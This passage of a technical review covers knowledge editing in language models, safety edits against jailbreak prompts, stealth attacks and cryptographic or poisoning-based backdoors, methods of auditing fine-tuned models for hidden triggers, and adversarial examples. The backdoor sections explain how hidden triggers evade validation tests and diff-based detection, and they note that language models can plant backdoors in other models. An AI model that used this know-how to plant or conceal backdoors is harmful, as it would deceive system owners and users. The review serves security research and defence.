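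The measured dimensions are much lower. The team estimated an intrinsic dimension of 16.7 in the jet-pack's feature space at layer 18 of GPT-J. At that dimension, the theorem limits false triggers to 0.22% of prompts for each edit, or up to about 22,000 a day in a service that handles ten million daily requests. The bounds for separate edits add up to 100% at about 460 edits, so they guarantee nothing beyond that number.

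The bound is conservative because it covers every possible edited prompt, including one in the densest part of the cloud. If the edited prompt is drawn at random from the same source, about 19 dimensions (measured at a threshold of −0.005) are enough for an average of one in a million, as with a corrector for a typical error.

Even if a model had 39 dimensions, a sample of 20,000 prompts could not confirm it, because the largest finite estimate from such a sample is about 28. With 28 dimensions, the theorem gives a bound of roughly one in 20,000. An engineer could learn about as much for a single edit by running the same 20,000 prompts and counting how many trigger the edit.

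### Tests on three language models

The team tested the edits on Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba 1.4B. The prompts came from two standard collections. MCF has short factual statements to complete, and ZsRE has questions. The team treated any answer that differed from the collection's as a hallucination, whether or not it was false. GPT-J, for example, completed "The language of X-Faktor was" with "created by the team of the same name". After an edit, it wrote "Hungarian, but the music was in English."

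The team made 1,000 single edits from each collection of prompts at various depths of each model. An edit succeeded if the first new token was correct and the full answer appeared in the text that followed. In the middle and later layers, almost no other prompt from the same collection triggered the detector.

Early layers were worse places for edits, partly because their intrinsic dimension is low. It was also harder to find a vector there that would lead to the right answer after passing through all the remaining layers. Sutton and colleagues recommend placing edits about halfway through the model, where the intrinsic dimension is highest.

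Side effects were measured by comparing how well the original and edited models predicted text that the original model had written. A ratio of 1 means no change. For single edits in the middle layers, the average ratio was 1.0007 for Llama 3 and 1.0008 for GPT-J. In later layers, most of the change came from losing the overwritten neuron. ROME, an older editing method, scored 1.036 and 1.068 on the same models.

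The team then built jet-packs with 1,000 or 4,000 edits from MCF. False triggers were again very rare, except in the early layers of Mamba, where many edits triggered one another's detectors. The table shows the results for 10,000 simultaneous edits in one layer of each model.

| Model | Edits that still worked | Other MCF prompts that triggered any edit | Theorem's limit for one edit |
|---|---|---|---|
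| Llama 3 8B | 99.8% | 0.08% | 0.18% |
| GPT-J | 100% | 0.02% | 0.27% |
| Mamba 1.4B | 100% | 0.06% | 0.48% |

All 10,000 edits together caused fewer false triggers than the theorem's upper limit for a single edit. The success rates are high partly because the jet-packs contained only edits that had already worked on their own. The false-trigger rates were measured on 10,877 MCF prompts, which the team describes as mostly unrelated to one another. They are therefore little evidence of what happens when a user asks a different question about an edited subject.

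### Stored edits and shared weights

The jet-pack is one of several methods that store each edit separately and switch it on for chosen inputs. Transformer-Patcher, published in 2023, also adds a neuron for each mistake, but it trains the detector by gradient descent and usually places it in the last layer.

*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) describes GRACE, a method that stores edits in a table beside one layer of the model. Each entry has a key (the feature vector of an input the model got wrong), a replacement vector and a radius. If a new input lies within the radius of the nearest key, GRACE uses the replacement vector. Otherwise, the model runs as before. For vectors of length one, this is the same test as a jet-pack detector's, because the distance between two vectors determines the angle between them. For example, a distance of 0.1 corresponds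 to an angle of 5.7 degrees.

Unlike the jet-pack, GRACE can change its radii as edits arrive. If a new error lies near an existing key and needs the same answer, GRACE enlarges that key's radius to include it. If the error needs a different answer, GRACE adds a key and sets both radii to half the distance between the two keys. This let 137 keys hold 1,000 edits to a small question-answering model, whose score on its original test fell only from 0.72 to 0.69. The side effects were larger in a classifier of US Supreme Court cases, whose accuracy on its original test fell from 99% to 81% after 381 edits.

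ROME and its successor MEMIT change weights that every input uses. They treat a matrix in the model as a memory that turns a "key" vector representing a subject, such as a person's name, into a "value" vector carrying facts about it. They adjust the whole matrix so that the chosen key gives a new value. MEMIT can make many edits at once and spreads the change over several layers.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *EVA*, set out MEMIT's formula. For one edit in one layer, it changes the output for any other key q by

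r × (k·C⁻¹q) / (1 + k·C⁻¹k)

where k is the edited key, r is the change needed in its value, and C summarises which directions ordinary keys use most. Multiplying by C⁻¹ protects those directions, much as the Fisher discriminant gives less weight to directions in which correct cases vary widely. However, the formula has no threshold. The change is zero only if k·C⁻¹q is exactly zero, so practically every input receives a little of every edit.

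These small changes can accumulate. Suppose each edit shifts an unrelated output by 1% of the size of a typical correction, in a random direction. After 100 edits the total shift is about 10%, and after 10,000 it is about as large as a typical correction. A detector with a threshold avoids this accumulation because it changes nothing for inputs outside its region.

### Rephrased questions

Sutton and colleagues did not test whether their edits work on rephrased questions, because they wanted each edit to affect only one prompt. Their tests with typing errors suggest that the edits generalise very little. A detector built for one mistyped version of a prompt seldom responded to other mistyped versions of it.

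For other methods, the results depend heavily on how researchers test them. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, compared the usual test with a more realistic one. In the usual test, researchers give the model the exact question used in the edit, with no instructions around it. They also feed it the correct answer token by token, so an early mistake can't affect later tokens, and they ignore anything the model would write after the answer. In the realistic test, the question follows an instruction, the model writes freely until it stops, and another language model judges the result.

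The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B on questions the model originally got wrong. The team made each edit to a fresh copy of the model. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning (further training) that changes only part of the model.

| Method | Same question, usual test | Same question, realistic test | Rephrased, usual test | Rephrased, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 86.5% | 57.0% |
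| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 88.6% | 56.6% |
| FT-M | 100% | 56.0% | 98.8% | 57.6% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 1.8% | 36.6% | 10.3% |

Part of the drop comes from what the models write after the answer. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one edited model gave the target answer, "April 1st", and then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". The usual test counts this as correct because it cuts the text off after the target.

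Adding an instruction before the question also reduced GRACE's success in the usual test from 99.8% to 41.2% on a sample of the same questions. When the model also had to write the answer without help, success fell to 3.6%. The instruction presumably moves the feature vector at the last token outside the key's radius. Jet-pack detectors are about as narrow, so they may well have the same weakness. Chatbots usually receive instructions and earlier messages before a question, so an engineer would need to build and test the edit with that text in place.

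*Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* found a similar gap with MEMIT. After editing, GPT-J picked the new answer in 86.6% of multiple-choice tests but wrote it in only 46.2% of cases. The unedited model already picked the new answer 61.4% of the time, so the multiple-choice score is a weak measure of what the edit achieved.

An engineer can make a stored edit cover more rephrasings by widening its region. At θ = 0.05, a jet-pack detector would cover every direction within 18 degrees instead of 5.7, but in most layers the theorem's upper limit on the share of random prompts that trigger it would then be at least 10%. Hartvigsen and colleagues measured the same trade-off by making 3,000 edits with different starting radii. With larger radii, GRACE answered more of the held-back rephrasings correctly but did more damage to the model's original answers.

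Editing a different layer can improve generalisation without widening the region. In that experiment, GRACE handled rephrased questions better in the interior layers than near the start or end of the model. Hartvigsen and colleagues suggest that layers are easier to edit when their representations of questions with the same meaning are close together. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats success on rephrased questions as the key check that an edit has done more than memorise its trigger.

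### Facts that follow from an edit

Changing one fact often makes other answers out of date. Hartvigsen and colleagues list this as a limitation of their editing method, GRACE, because it does not update those other answers. For example, if an edit changes the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID, the model's answer about the second-to-last pandemic should become swine flu, but GRACE leaves it unchanged.

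The jet-pack has the same limitation by design. Suppose an engineer corrects the answer to "To whom was Grete Stern married?" to Horacio Coppola. The question "Who was Horacio Coppola's wife?" has a different feature vector, so it will probably not trigger the edit. The model may then give contradictory answers about the same marriage. To prevent this, the engineer would have to think of each related question and edit its answer separately.

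Methods that change shared weights could in principle do better, because related questions may use the same key. But a correct answer does not show that the old fact is gone. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) points out that the usual tests examine only the text a model writes, so they cannot show whether an edit replaced the conflicting knowledge inside the model. If that knowledge remains, a question that asks about the fact in a different way may still produce the old answer.

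### Thousands of edits in a row

Owners find a model's errors one after another, so earlier edits have to survive later ones. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in sequence to Llama 3 8B and repeated their realistic test. After editing with ROME, the model gave the corrected answer to 0.1% of the edited questions, and after MEMIT, to none. In both cases it also lost almost all its correct answers to unrelated questions. With FT-M, it gave the corrected answer to 22.9% of the edited questions but kept only 0.4% of its correct answers to unrelated ones. With GRACE, it kept all its correct answers to unrelated questions but gave only 2.2% of the corrected answers.

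To see how the damage builds up, the team made 100 edits with MEMIT in five batches of 20. Most of the first batch worked at first, but the share that worked fell sharply as the team added more batches. The later batches were also less successful from the start. MEMIT worked best when all the edits were made at once, but even then fewer than 30% of 1,000 edits worked. An owner who receives error reports over several months could wait and make all the edits together, but the earlier errors would stay unfixed in the meantime.

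Newer methods perform better. *MEMOIR* (2025) reports results for a method of the same name after 15,000 successive edits to Llama 3, using questions from ZsRE. The edited model answered 87% of the edited questions and 78% of their rephrasings correctly, and 98% of unrelated answers stayed unchanged. GRACE scored 99%, 28% and 100% on the same measures. MEMIT had already fallen to zero on all three after 7,000 edits. GRACE's 99% is far above its score in the realistic test by Yang and colleagues, so MEMOIR's results might also be lower under those conditions.

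*Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) tested Llama 3 8B's general knowledge, mathematics and programming over the course of 10,000 edits. These skills declined more with ROME and MEMIT than with the paper's own method, RLSEdit. *HiEdit* (2026) made 8,000 edits one at a time. On one of its two datasets, several rival methods were highly selective, but many of their edits failed to take effect, did not extend to rephrasings or were later lost.

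Storing edits separately avoids gradual damage to shared weights, but the stored edits can still interfere with one another. *HoReN* (2026) notes that the rule for choosing among stored edits must still distinguish them as similar edits accumulate. GRACE does this by shrinking an old edit's radius when a conflicting edit is added nearby, so the old edit then covers fewer rephrasings.

### Editing out unsafe answers

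A factual correction can be useful even if it works for only one wording. A safety edit needs to work for other wordings too, because anyone who wants a harmful answer can keep rewording the request.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, tested whether one edit could cover many harmful requests. They built a benchmark, SafeEdit, from 540 harmful questions and 48 attack prompts, which are texts designed to get a model to answer them. ROME and MEMIT were not directly suitable because they need a clear subject to edit, which a harmful request may lack.

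The team's own method, DINM, compares a safe and an unsafe response to the same request and finds the layer where their feature vectors differ most. It then trains one matrix in that layer for a few steps on a single example of a refusal, penalising changes to the answer to one harmless question. DINM also adds a short instruction to every user's message to answer if the request is reasonable.

The team tested the edit and the instruction separately. The table shows how often the model responded safely when both the harmful question and the attack prompt differed from those used for the edit.

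| Version | Llama 2 7B Chat | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21% | 49% |
| Edit only | 52% | 61% |
| Instruction only | 55% | 75% |
| Edit and instruction | 78% | 94% |

A single edit did generalise, but the instruction alone had a larger effect on both models. The full method also had side effects. The edited Mistral model sometimes refused harmless questions, such as which city hosts the International Criminal Court, and DINM tended to make models repeat themselves. *Adaptive Detoxification* (2025) describes "over-editing" as a problem of existing editing methods and proposes a more selective method.

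Repetition can also make an edit look more successful than it is. In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied DINM to six models and found that many of the "safe" responses were nonsense, such as the word "car" repeated many times. Automatic safety checks accept such text because it contains nothing harmful. Strong edits nearly eliminated unsafe responses, but three of the models wrote almost nothing except repetitions. Only Qwen2-7B avoided the problem. Nonsense responses may therefore account for some of Mistral's 94% success rate in the earlier study.

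Dong and colleagues then chose gentler settings, counted repetition as a failure, and edited ten unsafe responses one after another. The number of failures fell steadily as the edits accumulated only in Llama 2 7B. In Ministral-8B, the edits interfered with one another and unsafe responses increased. Qwen2-7B got worse after more than eight edits. The benefits of editing in English mostly did not carry over to other languages, with Qwen2-7B as the main exception.

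EVA, the 2026 method from Wang, Qiu and colleagues, avoids MEMIT's need for a subject. It uses another language model to pick out the harmful word in a request, such as "hack", and averages that word's key over many sentences. It then applies MEMIT's formula to link the averaged key to a refusal. The team assumes that every attack refers to some harmful concept and that the model represents this concept in much the same way however the attacker disguises it.

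Tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that handles both images and text, partly support this assumption. One attack hides the harmful request by printing it inside a picture. On requests not used for editing, this attack succeeded 68% of the time before the model was edited. Edits based only on words reduced its success to 21%, and editing the key of an image token as well reduced it to zero. On another benchmark, which combines pictures and text, edits to words alone reduced the share of harmful responses only from 53% to 42%, while adding the image edits reduced it to 13%. The team again used a classifier that detects harmful content, so repetitive nonsense would probably have counted as a success for the edits.

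The edits caused a measurable loss of ordinary ability, though the team describes it as negligible. On MT-Bench, which scores general conversation out of ten, four of the five edited language models lost between 0.3 and 0.6 points, and one gained slightly. Editing too many image tokens also made the models refuse harmless requests.

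## Hidden edits made by an attacker

A good correction changes one answer and leaves the rest of the system alone. A saboteur wants the same thing, because a change without side effects is hard to notice. *On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Tyukin, Higham and Gorban, 2020) calls such sabotage a stealth attack. In the paper's setting, the system's owner keeps a secret validation set, a list of inputs with the system's original answers, and reruns it from time to time to check for changes. The attacker, who might be a disgruntled member of the development team, has not seen the list but wants to change the system's answer to one input, the trigger, without changing any answer on the list.

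### How many tests would expose the change

The attacker's change can be as small as one neuron that responds only when a feature vector lies on the trigger's side of a plane. The neuron works like a corrector, except that it separates the trigger from the owner's test inputs rather than an error from correctly handled cases.

Suppose the trigger's feature vector is a random point in the unit ball, and the M test inputs lie anywhere in the ball. By the excluded-volume argument, the chance that the tests expose the change is at most

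M / (2γ)ⁿ

where n is the dimension and γ, a number between ½ and 1, sets the margin, as α did for correctors. The limit grows in proportion to the number of tests but shrinks exponentially with the dimension.

With γ = 0.9 in 50 dimensions, 10,000 tests have less than a two-in-a-billion chance of exposing the change. The owner would need at least 2.9 trillion tests for a 50% chance. In 17 dimensions that minimum is about 11,000, and every ten extra dimensions multiply it by about 360.

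Many networks use an activation function called ReLU, which turns every negative sum into zero. In such a network, the added neuron contributes nothing to the answers on the list, so they stay exactly the same. With smoother activation functions, the neuron changes those answers slightly and may need unusually large weights.

A low dimension offers less protection than this bound suggests. Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2021), in *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks*, considered triggers at the outer edge of the region that contains the test inputs. For 10,000 tests in 20 dimensions, with γ = 0.9, placing the trigger there lowers the upper bound on the chance of exposure from 7.8% to 0.014%. As γ approaches 1, the bound approaches zero in any fixed number of dimensions.

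This stronger result requires the attacker to find a real input whose feature vector lands almost exactly on the intended point. In one example with 200 dimensions and 2,500 tests, the theorem guarantees a 96% chance of success if the vector misses by 1% of the trigger's distance from the centre. The guaranteed chance falls to about 10% if the vector misses by 5%, and there is no guarantee if it misses by 10%. Another theorem in the paper still guarantees an 89% chance with a 10% miss, but it requires the test inputs to be random and not too tightly clustered.

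### Experiments on image classifiers

The team made 20 attacks of each kind on networks that classify images. An attack counted as a success if the network gave the attacker's chosen answer to the trigger and none of its answers on the validation set changed.

| Images | Change to the network | Validation images | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Neuron added | 1,000 | 13 of 20 |
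| Handwritten digits | Neuron added | 2,475 | 20 of 20 |
| Handwritten digits | Neuron replaced | 2,475 | 17 of 20 |
| Handwritten digits, fewer dimensions | Neuron added | 2,475 | 10 of 20 |
| Handwritten digits, fewer dimensions | Neuron replaced | 2,475 | 8 of 20 |

With only 20 attempts, the true success rate on CIFAR-10 could be anywhere from about 41% to 85%. The failures there fit the theory because the attacks had few dimensions to work with. The feature vectors had 128 numbers, but only about nine were nonzero for a typical image.

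Restricting the digit attacks to fewer dimensions roughly halved their success rates. Placing the triggers twice as far from the original image's feature vector brought the rates back to 20 and 17 out of 20.

The digit triggers were visibly distorted, while the CIFAR-10 triggers looked very similar to ordinary pictures. The unmodified digit network gave 14 of the 20 triggers the same label as their source images, so most were not adversarial examples, which are altered inputs that fool an unmodified network.

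Replacing a neuron works because large networks contain neurons that barely affect their output. In the CIFAR-10 network, the team examined a layer of 128 neurons and found 85 that they could remove individually without changing any answer on the validation set. They also trained networks to recognize digits, using layers of different widths, and removed the neuron with the smallest output weights. This changed no answers in over 90% of the networks with 400 neurons in the layer, and in over 60% of those with ten.

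### Random triggers in language models

Sutton and colleagues extended the analysis to language models. Their selectivity theorem limits the chance that a random prompt triggers an edit made for a fixed prompt. In a companion theorem, the attacker instead draws the trigger at random, for example from all the versions of a sentence with a few typing errors. The chance that any particular test prompt triggers the edit is then at most 2^(−(1 + n)/2). This is the same formula as in the selectivity theorem, except that n is now the intrinsic dimension of the possible triggers' feature vectors.

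Each test prompt adds to the attacker's risk of detection. If the triggers have 39 dimensions, 10,000 test prompts have at most a 1% chance of exposing the change. With 17 dimensions, each prompt has up to a 0.2% chance of exposing it, and the theorem no longer limits the total chance once the owner runs 512 prompts. However, the attacker chooses the set of possible triggers and can measure its dimension in advance.

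The team tested this on the three language models they had used for corrections. For one kind of attack, they added random typing errors to 500 prompts from each of their two collections. For two other kinds, they used 300 prompts from each and put an out-of-place sentence before the question, either a random one from Wikipedia or a fixed one with typing errors. An owner who tests the clean question would probably not think to test these versions.

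Other misspellings seldom triggered the planted answer, and the models' answers to similar prompts stayed nearly the same. The edit required no training data and often only a laptop. Someone who later came across the planted answer might mistake it for an ordinary hallucination. The possible harm is greater when a model can run code or write to a database.

### Why an editable model is easier to attack

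Sutton and colleagues conclude that a model that is easier to edit is also more vulnerable to stealth attacks. A high intrinsic dimension keeps both corrections and attacks from affecting other prompts. The middle layers, usually the best place for a correction, are therefore also where testing is least likely to reveal an attack.

In 2021, Tyukin and colleagues recommended narrowing layers and removing redundant neurons, so that an attacker has fewer dimensions and fewer places to hide a change. These measures would also make the owner's corrections less selective. They may not be enough, since the digit attacks recovered from the loss of dimensions.

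The link between how easily a model can be edited and how vulnerable it is to hidden attacks is weaker than the conclusion implies. Both theorems give upper limits on accidental triggering, so a low dimension removes the attacker's guarantee but doesn't show that tests would catch the attack. A model is "easier to edit" only in the sense that an edit stays confined to its target, and such edits generalise poorly. Sutton and colleagues suggest that a model's intrinsic dimension depends partly on its training. Developers may therefore be able to influence it, but nobody can yet lower it for attackers without also lowering it for developers.

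### Advantages of the attacker and the owner

The attacker must be able to change the model's weights, and sending it prompts is not enough. Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, found that some general-purpose language models can now plant hidden behaviour in another model by editing its weights, but this also requires write access.

An attacker with that access has two advantages over the owner. The attacker chooses the trigger, whereas the owner must learn of an error before correcting it. The separation theorems' main weakness is their assumption that the error is random, and the attacker can make that assumption true by drawing the trigger at random.

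The attacker also has no need for generalisation, since one working input may be enough.

But the attacker has to get that exact input to the system after its release. Instructions that a company adds to every prompt could disable a trigger in a language model, just as an added instruction disabled most edits made with GRACE. Owners can't rely on this, because an attacker inside the company may know the instructions.

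### Backdoors protected by cryptography

A stealth attack is one kind of backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies backdoors planted by a company hired to train a model. In the paper's example, a bank hires a contractor to train a system that approves loans. The contractor could secretly sell applicants advice on which small details to change, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the system always approves their loans.

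One construction by Goldwasser and colleagues uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model checks whether the details of an input form a valid signature, and if so it gives the answer the attacker wants. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. This works for any model if there are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, called one-way functions, as most cryptography assumes. Someone who reads the weights may still notice the signature check, which the construction is not designed to hide.

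The other main construction stays hidden even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to simple networks with one hidden layer, whose weights are random and never trained. The contractor runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. An inspector would have to solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard to tell the result from an untampered model. A drawback for the attacker is that anyone who learns how one input was altered can apply the same alteration to any other.

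For stealth attacks, Tyukin and colleagues use geometry to prove that tests chosen without knowledge of the trigger will probably miss it. Their proofs need no unproven assumption about computation, but they don't protect the attacker from someone who examines the weights, since the added neuron's weights point towards the trigger. The cryptographic guarantees cover every efficient search, including one by an inspector who chooses each test based on the last result, but they depend on unproven assumptions. Goldwasser and colleagues also leave open whether the version hidden in the random numbers would survive the further training that most networks receive.

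Further training by the owner may not help against the signature version. The team proves that any network can be rewritten, with one extra layer, so that it computes the same function and gradient descent no longer changes it. They suggest two other remedies:

- The owner can supply the random numbers and demand proof that the contractor ran the agreed algorithm. This doesn't help an owner who relies on the contractor to design the training.
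- The owner can add noise to each input several times and average the answers. This neutralises a backdoor if the alteration that activates it is much smaller than the noise, but an attacker who expects the noise can use a larger alteration.

An attacker who can only add bad examples to the training data cannot get this kind of protection. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this for backdoors whose secret rule reaches the model only through the labels of those examples. If training can teach the model the rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by the same training. In experiments on four language models, the backdoored models followed a simple secret rule with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models learned it with 85–93% accuracy. When the rule was hard to learn from examples, both stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing.

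Kaneko's proof assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, so it offers little help against a stealth attack, in which the attacker edits the weights directly and there may be only one trigger to find.

### Checking the weights against a trusted copy

An owner who has a clean copy of the model can detect an edit without guessing the trigger. Tyukin and colleagues suggest computing a hash, a short code derived from all the weights, and comparing it with the hash of the clean copy. With a well-designed hash, changing even one weight practically always changes the code. The check works equally well in any number of dimensions, and the owner can repeat it while the system is running.

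A hash shows only whether the file has changed since the trusted copy was made. If the attacker trained the model, or tampered with it before the owner received it, there may be no clean copy to compare it with. Sutton and colleagues therefore warn that using a language model means trusting every person and computer that has had access to its weights. Restricting who can change the weights reduces the number of people the owner has to trust.

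The owner's corrections also change the hash, so each authorised change needs a record and a new trusted copy. Storing corrections in a jet-pack makes this easier because each correction has its own row and column. The owner can then check that every correction matches an approved request and that the rest of the model is unchanged.

### Comparing versions that are meant to differ

Hashes are of little use when someone has fine-tuned a model for a new purpose, because many of the weights are then supposed to change. Researchers have recently developed methods that try to find out what the fine-tuning taught the model, without knowing the trigger or the training data. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared three families of them:

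- Methods based on Watch the Weights find the main directions in which the weights changed.
- The Activation Difference Lens measures how the model's feature vectors shifted on ordinary text.
- Diff Mining finds the tokens whose scores rose most often on ordinary text.

The team planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with four billion weights, and varied the training to produce 12 test cases. They turned each method's findings into a ranked list of tokens, and a method did well if a word for the hidden behaviour appeared near the top. The best method, which compared weights, put such a word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 cases.

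One backdoor made the model mention whales when the prompt contained a code. The table shows the highest position of a whale-related word, out of 72,558 entries, for the best method in each family. The last three columns show results for versions of the backdoor designed to escape detection.

| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | Trained to leave no trace on ordinary text | Neurons reordered, same behaviour | Only the matrices that read the feature vector changed |
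|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Feature vectors | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Output scores | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

No method found the whales in every version, so an auditor needs to compare both the weights and the model's behaviour. An attacker might combine the disguises, which the team did not test.

The conditions also favoured the auditor. Between 20% and 50% of the training examples contained the backdoor, far more than an attacker would need to hide in a large, otherwise legitimate dataset. The team knew which words to look for, while a real auditor would have to recognise a suspicious word in the list. Even a suspicious word might reflect harmless training. In one case, a control model trained on the trigger with only normal answers produced equally suspicious results.

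Petrowitsch and colleagues also tried to find the triggers by looking at what the changed weights respond to. A trigger word ranked first or second in four of six models, but 112th and 811th in the other two. The trigger also ranked high in the control models for the four successes, so an auditor would have to test whether each candidate changes the model's answers.

All these backdoors came from training, and a stealth edit to one neuron would leave different evidence. If the edit were the only change, comparing the weights would reveal it immediately, because only a single row and column would differ. Comparing the models on ordinary text would probably miss it, because the neuron is inactive on such text. If the attacker made the edit during a large fine-tuning project, comparing the weights could miss it too, since the methods tested here keep only the four strongest directions of change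 in each matrix.

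## Small input changes that flip a classifier's answer

An attacker who can't change a model's weights can change its input. In *Can We Rely on AI?*, Higham (2023) altered a photograph of a golden retriever so slightly that a person would see no difference, and an image-recognition network labelled it a cabbage butterfly. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example.

To find such a change, an attacker usually calculates a gradient, which shows how much the network's error would grow if each pixel changed a little. Shifting every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error is often enough to change the answer. Calculating the gradient requires access to the network's inner workings, but an attacker who sees only the outputs can estimate it by trying small changes to the input.

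The same networks usually still give the right answer when random noise changes the image far more than an attack does. An engineer who tests a network with noise may therefore conclude that it is stable even though almost every image is open to attack.

### Why noise misses a nearby boundary

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, explain the difference with the geometry behind correctors. They treat an image as a point with one coordinate for each pixel value. Suppose this point lies at distance ε from a flat boundary, beyond which the network gives another answer. The shortest change that crosses the boundary has length ε and runs at right angles to it. A random change, drawn evenly from a ball of radius δ around the image, crosses with a probability of at most

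½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

where n is the number of dimensions. This is the cap bound from the ball theorem, with the image at the centre and the noise in place of the other points. Noise rarely crosses because it spreads its length over all n dimensions, and only about δ/√n of it points towards the boundary.

A CIFAR-10 image consists of n = 3,072 numbers. If random noise is twice as long as the shortest change that flips the classifier's answer, its chance of crossing a flat decision boundary is at most about 10⁻¹⁹². This bound rises to 3 × 10⁻²⁸ at five times the length of the shortest change, and to 1 in 10 million at ten times. Noise crosses the boundary often only when its length approaches √n times that of the shortest change, or about 55 times for CIFAR-10. At that length about one draw in six crosses, but the noise would usually ruin the picture.

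### Two overlapping balls

This bound applies to a single image at a known distance from the boundary. Sutton and colleagues use a two-class model to show that nearly all of a classifier's inputs can be in this position. Each class fills a ball of radius one, and the centres of the balls are 2ε apart, so the balls overlap almost completely when ε = 0.05. The classifier's boundary is a plane halfway between the centres.

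If the points are spread evenly, this classifier is right about 53% of the time in two dimensions, but in 10,000 dimensions it misclassifies fewer than two points in a million. Almost all of a high-dimensional ball lies near any chosen equator, so almost every point is about 0.05 from the dividing plane, on the correct side.

The same concentration makes the classifier vulnerable. In 10,000 dimensions, a deliberately chosen change of length 0.1 can push all but two points in a million to the wrong side, while a random change of that length leaves at most about three in 100,000 on the wrong side. An attacker can compute the best direction exactly from the gradient. The results also hold for non-uniform distributions if the density stays within a fixed multiple of the uniform density. This condition is a simple version of smeared absolute continuity.

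One harmful change tends to work on many inputs. Suppose a change carries one point more than γ past the boundary. Sutton and colleagues prove that it also flips another random point of the same class with a probability of at least

(1 − A(1 − γ²/4)^(n/2))²

where A is 1 for an even spread and larger for denser distributions. With an even spread and γ = 0.1, the change fails for at most about seven pairs of points in a million in 10,000 dimensions. In 100 dimensions, the theorem guarantees success for only about 1% of pairs. High dimension helps the attacker because typical points of a class all lie at nearly the same distance from the boundary, so a change that carries one of them well past it carries the others across too.

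In the model, shifting one ball by 2ε along the line between the centres places it exactly on top of the other. An altered point can therefore be indistinguishable from an ordinary member of the other class, and no corrector could pick it out. But an altered photograph of a dog still looks like a dog to a person, so the photograph must contain information that the model leaves out and that a better classifier could use.

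### How a margin hides the weakness

Sutton and colleagues show that a gap between the data and the boundary, which engineers usually welcome, makes noise less useful for testing the classifier. They consider a ball cut into two halves, one for each class, with the boundary in the gap between the flat faces.

If the ball's two halves touch, many points lie very close to the boundary. Noise as long as the ball's radius then flips at least 12% of points in any dimension. If each half lies 0.05 from the boundary, the same noise flips fewer than one point in a million in 10,000 dimensions, but a deliberately chosen change only slightly longer than 0.05 still flips most points.

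The gap protects against changes shorter than 0.05. An engineer may mistake the noise test results for evidence that it also protects against longer ones.

### Other arguments that adversarial examples are hard to avoid

Tyukin and colleagues proved a related result in their 2020 paper on stealth attacks. Suppose the points of one class are spread evenly through a ball, and a change of length Δ from any point on its surface is enough to change the classifier's answer. In 50 dimensions, 99.5% of the class lies within a tenth of the radius from the surface, so each of those points has an adversarial example within a tenth of the radius plus Δ. The share is at least 65% in ten dimensions and at least 41% in five. They conclude that robustness requires either a low dimension or data concentrated in dense regions, whereas correctors benefit from a high dimension and spread-out data.

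The problem persists in some models even with dense clusters. In 2021, Gorban and colleagues proved a theorem about such clusters, which they call the theorem of high-dimensional vulnerability. In the theorem, two patterns are compact sets in an infinite-dimensional space. A compact set may extend far in a few directions, but it must become arbitrarily thin in the rest. For almost every shift of the second pattern, including arbitrarily small ones, a flat boundary separates the first pattern from the shifted second one.

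The two patterns may even be identical at the start. If we lift a flat sheet of paper slightly off a table, a plane fits between its old and new positions. This doesn't work with a solid ball, because most of the lifted ball still overlaps its old position. In infinitely many dimensions, however, a slight shift can separate any compact pattern from its old position, just as it does with the sheet.

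The proof replaces the two patterns with their convex hulls, which are also compact. After the shift, the hulls intersect only if the shift belongs to a particular compact set. In infinitely many dimensions, a compact set contains no ball, so some tiny shift lies outside this one. The hulls are then disjoint, and a standard theorem guarantees a flat boundary between them. One tiny shift can also separate a pattern from every other pattern in an infinite list.

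Gorban and colleagues suggest that this theorem might explain why adversarial examples are so common. It shows that a tiny change can move every cat picture out of the region that cat pictures normally occupy. Whether the network then gives the wrong answer depends on how it behaves outside that region, which the theorem does not cover. Real images also have a finite number of dimensions, which limits how small the change can be.

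### Tests on image classifiers

Sutton and colleagues tested their account on four collections of images. For three of them, they trained separate networks to distinguish pairs of classes, such as aeroplanes and cats. To attack each correctly classified image, they calculated one gradient, tried changes of 256 lengths from 0 to 5 in that direction, and recorded the shortest one that flipped the classifier's answer.

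They then tried 2,000 random changes on each image they had successfully attacked. These changes were up to two, five or ten times as long as the recorded attack. An image counted as flipped if at least one of the 2,000 changed the answer. The table shows results for test images. In the first three rows, each figure is the median over several pairs of classes.

| Images | Numbers per image | Open to attack | Flipped by noise up to 2 times longer | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
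|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 784 | 53.0% | 0.1% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.0% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
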